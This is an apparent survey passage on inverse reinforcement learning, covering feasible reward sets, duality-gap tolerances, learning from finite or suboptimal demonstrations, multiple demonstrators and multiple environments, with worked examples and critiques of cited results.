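An observer who does not have to act can report the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, grade every reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under that reward. Feasible rewards have a shortfall of zero, and the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0) has a shortfall of 0.35. They prefer grades because, as they prove, the feasible set cannot be learned efficiently from samples when the state space is large, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They also give an efficient algorithm for sorting rewards by grade.

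Even when rewards are graded, planning still requires a rule for choosing one. The zero reward has a perfect grade, and dividing the prior by ten cuts its shortfall to 0.035 without changing any decision.

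## Estimated and suboptimal demonstrations

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the expert's occupancy measure d_E and the transition matrix P exactly, and that the expert is optimal. In practice, the observer has a finite set of recordings, often of people who make mistakes.

Suppose the observer has N recorded trajectories of H steps each. The natural estimate of d_E counts how often each state-action pair occurs at each step:

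d̂(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_{h<H} γ^h · (share of trajectories with the pair (s,a) at step h)

In the running example, the expert moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. If it produces ten trajectories of three steps, six of which happen to start in state 1, the estimated occupancy measure is (0, 0.3, 0.575, 0), while the true one is (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0). The entries of the estimate sum to 0.875 because the trajectories omit the steps after the third, which carry 1/8 of the discounted weight. The flow constraints require a balance of 0.25 in each state, but the estimate gives 0.3 in state 1 and 0.1375 in state 2.

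An estimate outside Φ distorts the comparison of returns. Under the shaping reward (1, 2, 0, −1), every policy has a return of 0.5 but the estimate gives 0.6, so the expert seems to do better than any policy can. Under a constant reward of 1, the estimate gives 0.875, so the expert seems to fall short even though every policy has the same return. An observer who knows P can avoid both errors by normalising d̂ in each state to get a policy, then computing that policy's occupancy measure. In the example, this gives d_E exactly.

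Errors in the support are harder to correct. An action that the expert takes on 1% of its visits to a state is absent from a record of 100 visits with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. The action's condition is an equation if it appears in the record and an inequality if it does not, so the dimension of the estimated cone depends on whether the record happens to include it. A single recording error can also exclude the true reward, as the expert's occasional slip did earlier.

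### A tolerance on the duality gap

Both problems ease if the observer accepts a reward r whenever the expert's return is within ε of the best possible one. By duality, this holds exactly when some potential V satisfies

V(s) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a

(1 − γ) · μ0·V − r·d_E ≤ ε

The second line replaces a duality gap of zero by a gap of at most ε. Both lines are linear in r and V together, so the accepted rewards still form a polyhedron. We can also describe this polyhedron by one inequality, r·(d − d_E) ≤ ε, for each vertex d of Φ. In the example these are

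2·r(1,stay) ≤ r(1,move) + r(2,stay) + 4ε

2·r(2,move) ≤ 3·r(2,stay) − r(1,move) + 4ε

3·r(1,stay) + r(2,move) ≤ r(1,move) + 3·r(2,stay) + 4ε

The third inequality, which compares the expert with the agent that does the opposite in both states, was redundant without a tolerance. With ε > 0, the other two imply only a weaker version with 8ε on the right-hand side, so the third excludes some rewards that they allow.

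The tolerance also reduces how much a prior must be corrected. For the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0), the smallest total correction falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.35 the prior needs no change. But with a tolerance, the polyhedron is no longer a cone. Scaling a reward down also shrinks the gap, so a tolerance is meaningful only relative to a fixed reward scale.

### Minimising the gap and measuring the fit

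An observer who has not chosen a tolerance can look for the reward with the smallest gap. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) sets up an inverse program of this kind for decision processes, using duality arguments like Ahuja and Orlin's. When the expert is suboptimal, the potential in the program's solution is the optimal value function for the chosen cost, and the learner's policy is optimal for that cost, though the expert's policy need not be.

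Chan, Lee and Terekhov look for an objective of unit length and the smallest shift of the observed point that makes the shifted point optimal. When the linear program's feasible set has full dimension, this problem has a closed-form solution. The objective is the normal vector of the constraint nearest the observed point. One of their versions measures the error by the duality gap instead of the size of the shift.

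Φ does not have full dimension, but we can apply their result in the example after using shaping to make the rewards for moving equal zero. Each constraint d(s,a) ≥ 0 then corresponds, up to shaping, to a reward that penalises the pair (s,a) by 1. The gap under that reward is the expert's occupancy of the pair, so the best fit penalises the pair the expert uses least. An expert that makes the wrong choice on 1% of visits to each state has the occupancy measure (0.0026, 0.2525, 0.7376, 0.0075). For this expert, exact optimality allows only shaping rewards, whereas the closed-form solution penalises staying in state 1, with a gap of 0.0026.

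Chan, Lee and Terekhov also propose a measure of fit, the coefficient of complementarity, which lies between 0 and 1 like R² in regression. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) writes it as

1 − (error of the fitted objective) / (average error of the objectives that the constraints supply)

and extends it from one observed decision to many. In the example the average error is always 1/4, because the four errors are the entries of the occupancy measure. The expert with slips therefore scores 0.99, and an agent that uses all four pairs equally often scores 0.

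We can use the coefficient to compare models of the expert. For the expert with slips, the best reward that depends only on the state scores 0.97, which suggests that this restriction worsens the fit only slightly, while the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0) scores 0.11. But a reward can score high without being informative. The penalty on staying in state 1 makes a policy that always moves as good as the intended one. In a process with 40 state-action pairs, an agent that acts at random but avoids one pair scores 1.

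### Learning from recordings alone

The tolerance above still assumes that the observer knows P. In 2024, Kim and colleagues dropped that assumption, so that the recorded trajectories are the only source of information about both the expert and the transitions. They describe every policy by its occupancy ratio,

w(s,a) = d(s,a) / d_E(s,a)

which equals 1 for the expert on each pair it uses. In terms of w, the flow constraint for state s′ becomes

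Σ_a d_E(s′,a) · w(s′,a) − γ · Σ_{s,a} d_E(s,a) · P(s′|s,a) · w(s,a) = (1 − γ) · μ0(s′)

The product d_E(s,a)·P(s′|s,a) is the discounted frequency with which the expert takes action a in state s and moves to s′. The observer can estimate it by counting transitions, without estimating P separately.

With counts in place of the true frequencies, the expert itself may violate the constraints. In the ten trajectories above, the two constraints fail by 0.05 and 0.1125 when w = 1. Kim and colleagues therefore require only that the total violation be at most some ε_x, which here must be at least 0.1625 for the expert to remain feasible. Taking the dual of the relaxed program turns the gap condition into

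(1 − γ) · μ0·V + ε_x · max_s |V(s)| − r·d̂ ≤ ε_g

together with the usual inequalities on the recorded pairs and the bounds −1 ≤ r ≤ 1. The set of accepted rewards is again a polyhedron. The two tolerances have opposite effects: raising ε_g admits more rewards, while raising ε_x admits fewer, because it lets more candidate policies compete with the expert.

Their theorem covers the policies whose occupancy ratios are at most B, which they call the confidence set. It states that with probability at least 1 − 3δ, none of these policies beats the expert by more than

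ε_g + (1 + B)·γ^H + (1 − γ^H)·√(2·log(1/δ)/N) + B·(1 − γ^H)·√(2|S||A|·log(2/δ)/N)

under a reward from the set. The second term comes from cutting the trajectories off after H steps. The last term gives the rate, √(|S||A|/N). The proof first bounds the error in the expert's estimated return. It then shows that the ratios of the competing policies probably satisfy the relaxed constraints, so weak duality limits how much they can gain on the recorded data. Finally it bounds the error in the competitors' estimated returns, which B can magnify. The proof treats r as fixed in advance, although the observer chooses it after seeing the data. Bounding the total error of d̂ instead repairs this step and leaves the rate unchanged.

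More seriously, the guarantee covers only policies that use no pair the expert avoids, because a ratio cannot describe any other policy. Kim and colleagues, however, state that it covers every policy when B is large enough. Suppose the observer has unlimited recordings of the expert in the running example, all of them very long. They never show the expert staying in state 1 or moving in state 2, so the method checks no inequality for these pairs and sets their rewards to zero. It then accepts (0, −1, −1, 0) with a gap of zero, using V = (−2, −2). Under this reward the expert returns −1, the worst possible result, and the agent that does the opposite returns 0. When a deterministic expert visits every state, no other policy uses only the expert's pairs, so the guarantee does not compare the expert with any other policy.

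The experiments avoid this problem because the expert uses every action. Each process has 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.95 and randomly drawn transitions. In every state, one action earns 1 and the other 0.9, and the expert takes the better one 52% of the time. Kim and colleagues recorded trajectories of 20 steps and ran 200 trials for each sample size. They measured the error of a learned reward as the total absolute difference, from 0 to 2, between the occupancy measures of the best policies under the learned and the true reward. The linear program generally had lower errors than a maximum-likelihood method, and it did better with ε_g = 0.001/√N than with 0.01/√N. Adding human comparisons of pairs of trajectories reduced the error further. Each comparison adds one linear inequality on the reward.

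The theorem does not explain these results. The experiments used B = 100, so the term for cut-off trajectories alone is 101·0.95²⁰, about 36, while no policy can beat another by more than 2. Reducing that term below 0.1 would require trajectories of 135 steps, and reducing the last term below 0.1 with δ = 0.1 would require about 120 million trajectories. The tolerance ε_g is also far smaller than the expert's true shortfall of 0.048, so the true reward could meet it only if scaled down. The information about which action is better probably came from the baseline rule. A third of the trajectories came from a policy that chooses at random, and the expert takes the better action slightly more often than that policy.

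### What other estimators need to observe

Other researchers estimate the entire feasible set and measure the error by the distance between the estimated and true sets. Their methods differ mainly in how the observer gets data about actions the expert does not take.

The most generous assumption is a generative model, which lets the observer request a sample of the next state for any pair. In this setting, according to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues gave the first upper bound on the number of samples for discounted processes. Metelli and colleagues later studied processes that stop after H steps and proved that any method needs a number of samples of order

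(H³·|S||A| / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + |S|)

in the worst case to estimate the set within ε with probability 1 − δ. Sampling every pair equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The extra |S| in the bracket reflects the size of the target. The feasible set contains a reward for every potential, so the observer must estimate expected next-state values for all potentials at once, which amounts to estimating the whole next-state distribution.

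An observer without a generative model may still be able to act in the environment, but it has to reach a state before it can try an action there. *Offline Inverse RL* describes AceIRL, a 2022 algorithm for this setting. With only a fixed batch of data, the observer may never learn what some actions do. For this case, Zhao, Wang and Bai describe each feasible reward by a value function and a set of advantages. Their upper bound on the number of samples is of order H⁴|S|²C/ε², where C measures how poorly the data cover the relevant behaviour. They also lower the rewards of rarely recorded state-action pairs. The resulting set of rewards is not convex, as Kim and colleagues point out, and is therefore harder to optimise over than a polyhedron.

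According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), *Offline Inverse RL* instead estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set from a batch collected by some behaviour policy. It proves that these are the tightest ones the data can support. In the running example, suppose the observer has recordings of the expert alone. With r(1,move) = 0 and r(2,stay) = 1, the expert's values are V = (1, 2). Staying in state 1 must not be worth more than 1, but the observer doesn't know where "stay" leads. If it leads to state 2, r(1,stay) can be at most 0, and if it leads back to state 1, at most 0.5. The subset therefore contains the rewards with r(1,stay) ≤ 0, which explain the expert wherever "stay" leads. The superset contains those with r(1,stay) ≤ 0.5, which explain the expert in at least one case. The true limit is 0.5, because "stay" actually leads back to state 1.

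### Several demonstrators with known shortfalls

Observing several demonstrators can make up for the weaknesses of each one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal expert and several worse ones, such as a professional racing driver and several amateurs. For each worse expert i, the observer knows a bound ξ_i on how far its value falls below the optimal expert's in any state.

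This information limits the penalties λ in the decomposition r = (E − γP)V − λ, which have no upper bound when only an optimal expert is observed. A worse expert incurs the penalty each time it uses a penalised pair, and its total discounted penalty from any state cannot exceed ξ_i. Suppose the worse expert in the running example always stays. Starting in state 1, it incurs λ₁ at every step, for a discounted total of 2λ₁, so λ₁ ≤ ξ/2. With r(1,move) = 0 and r(2,stay) = 0.6, the optimal expert's behaviour implies only that r(1,stay) ≤ 0.3. If ξ = 0.2, the observer also learns that r(1,stay) ≥ 0.2. The penalty on moving in state 2 remains unbounded because neither expert moves there.

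Poiani and colleagues prove that learning from several experts always requires at least as much data as learning from one, and can require much more if the worse experts take some actions rarely. Sampling every state-action pair equally often is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when each ξ_i is at most the smallest probability that enters their bound.

In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert altogether. The observer has occupancy measures d¹, …, d^K from K demonstrators and a declared level ε^k for each, which is an upper bound on that demonstrator's shortfall in return. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator falls short by more than its level. The joint feasible set is the intersection of the K individual sets, and consists of the rewards r, non-negative and summing to one, for which some V satisfies

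V(s) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a

(1 − γ) · μ0·V − r·d^k ≤ ε^k for every k

One potential is enough for all demonstrators because the optimal value function for r gives the smallest possible gap for each of them. Each additional demonstrator therefore adds one inequality, which cannot enlarge the feasible set.

Suppose the true reward in the example is (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), which gives 1/2 for being in state 2. The optimal policy is again to move in state 1 and stay in state 2, but no demonstrator follows it. One demonstrator always stays and another always moves, and the observer knows that each falls short by 0.125. The table shows the shortfalls under four rewards. The last demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose between staying and moving at every visit to state 1, and always stays in state 2.

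| Reward | Always stay | Always move | Coin toss in state 1 | Optimal policy for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), the true one | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.25 |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two demonstrators exclude the reward (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), because always moving would fall short of optimal by 0.5 under that reward. They cannot exclude (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which rewards being in the wrong state, because both demonstrators spend half their time in each state. The demonstrator that tosses a coin excludes this second reward if the observer declares the demonstrator's true shortfall of 0.042. No demonstrator can exclude the constant reward.

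### When another demonstrator helps

A new demonstrator strictly shrinks the feasible set exactly when its declared level is below its largest shortfall over the rewards that are still feasible. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let Z be the set of pairs earlier demonstrators used, and let α be the weight the new one gives to pairs outside Z. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's level is below α/|Z|. To prove this, they assign a reward of 1/|Z| to every pair in Z and 0 to the rest. This reward is feasible because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, and the new demonstrator falls short by α/|Z|.

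This condition can fail even when an added demonstrator is useful. In the example, the first two demonstrators already use all four pairs, so α is zero and the condition cannot hold. Yet adding the demonstrator that tosses a coin reduces the optimal policy's worst shortfall over all feasible rewards from 0.25 to 0.0625.

Kim and colleagues bound this worst shortfall in two recovery theorems. When it goes to zero, every feasible reward approaches the set of rewards under which the optimal policy d* is optimal. Both theorems assume that the declared levels do not exclude the target rewards.

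One theorem applies when the demonstrators are close to optimal. The worst shortfall is at most the smallest value of

Σ_{s,a} |d(s,a) − d*(s,a)| + ε

over all weighted averages (d, ε) of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and levels. In the example with three demonstrators this bound is 0.375, six times the true value. An expert that makes one slip in a hundred in state 1, with its true shortfall as the declared level, gives a bound of about 0.006.

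The other theorem replaces closeness with coverage. Take any reward r̃ under which d* falls short by more than some δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, with two properties. Under r′, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its declared level, and moving from r′ to r̃ increases the lead of d* over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall under r̃ is then

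(shortfall of d* under r̃) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d^k) + (shortfall of k under r′)

The first term exceeds δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least ε^k − δ. Their sum exceeds ε^k, so r̃ is not feasible. If such a demonstrator exists for every bad reward, the worst shortfall is at most δ. Kim and colleagues show that finitely many demonstrators are enough if the condition also holds at the boundary.

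The coverage theorem depends heavily on the declared levels. If they are more than δ too high, there may be no reward r′ that comes close enough to the limit, and if they are too low, the true reward may be infeasible. Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer who doesn't know the levels should start with generous ones and lower them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data.

### Tests with imperfect demonstrators

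Kim and colleagues compare their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most likely for agents that also value randomness. Many bad demonstrators can mislead that method. Suppose one state has two actions, a good demonstrator takes the first action 99% of the time, and nine bad ones always take the second. A single reward fitted to all ten with equal weight favours the second action. If the observer instead declares a suboptimality level of 0.01 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others, the bad demonstrators exclude no rewards, and the joint feasible set contains only rewards under which the second action is better than the first by at most about 0.01. Giving the bad demonstrators less weight in the likelihood only raises the number needed to mislead maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The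 joint feasible set avoids the problem here because the observer already knows which demonstrator is good.

The main experiment uses a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each leading from an entrance to an exit, that agents can use as shortcuts if they know them. In one case, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so later demonstrators are better and the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single portal, so adding demonstrators increases coverage but not quality. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the observer chose a reward by the baseline rule. The table gives the mean shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

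| Demonstrators | Method | K = 1 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| increasingly skilled | joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| increasingly skilled | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| one portal each | joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| one portal each | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is consistent with the coverage theorem, since the shortfall falls by almost nine tenths even though no demonstrator is close to optimal, but it doesn't test the theorem's conditions. All demonstrators had a declared level of 0.1, whatever their quality. The simple condition for shrinking the set could not be met, because a single demonstrator that can start in any of the 400 cells already visits at least 400 state-action pairs, so the threshold is at most 1/400. The measure of success is also incomplete, because a constant reward, which the baseline rule excludes, would score a perfect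 zero.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A solution is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever the problem needed another. Here the method replaces the linear program with a loss function that penalises violations of the program's constraints, and it learns the advantages directly.

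The test was whether the model scored the correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool name. It did so in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, averaging 70.2% over one to five demonstrators. The maximum entropy method did so in 32.3% of cases, which is worse than chance. Part of the advantage may come from the baseline, a solution with placeholders in every position. Correct tool names appear in some demonstrations and never in the baseline, so the comparison itself favours them. Neither experiment separates this effect from the effect of intersecting the feasible sets.

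### Several environments

Demonstrations in environments with different transitions can exclude shaping rewards and give information about V, which additional demonstrators in a single environment cannot do. The observer looks for one reward r that explains the behaviour in every environment, with a separate potential for each, because the same reward leads to different values under different transitions. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 environments, the program has 40 reward variables and 50 potential variables. It remains linear if each environment also has its own tolerance, which protects the result from a single mistake in any one of them.

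The choice of environments determines how much the observer learns. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments and watch the agent act in each. If the observer can choose any transitions for the given states and actions, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as precisely as theoretically possible.

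The running example shows why so few experiments are enough. Let r(1,move) = 0 and r(2,stay) = 0.6, and suppose the observer knows that r(1,stay) lies between 0 and 0.3. The observer can set the probability q that an attempt to leave state 1 succeeds. Repeatedly trying to leave is worth 1.2q/(1 + q), and staying is worth 2·r(1,stay), so the agent stays only if r(1,stay) is at least 0.6q/(1 + q). The observer can choose q to put this threshold in the middle of the remaining range, so each choice the agent makes halves the range, as in the repeated tasks of Amin and colleagues. Ten experiments narrow it to about 0.0003.

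Amin and Singh show that if the observer can only choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy strategy that always picks the environment expected to be most informative is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Amin and colleagues point out that earlier work with several environments took the environments as given and aimed to reproduce the agent's behaviour in them, while their own repeated tasks are meant to produce a reward that also works in new environments.
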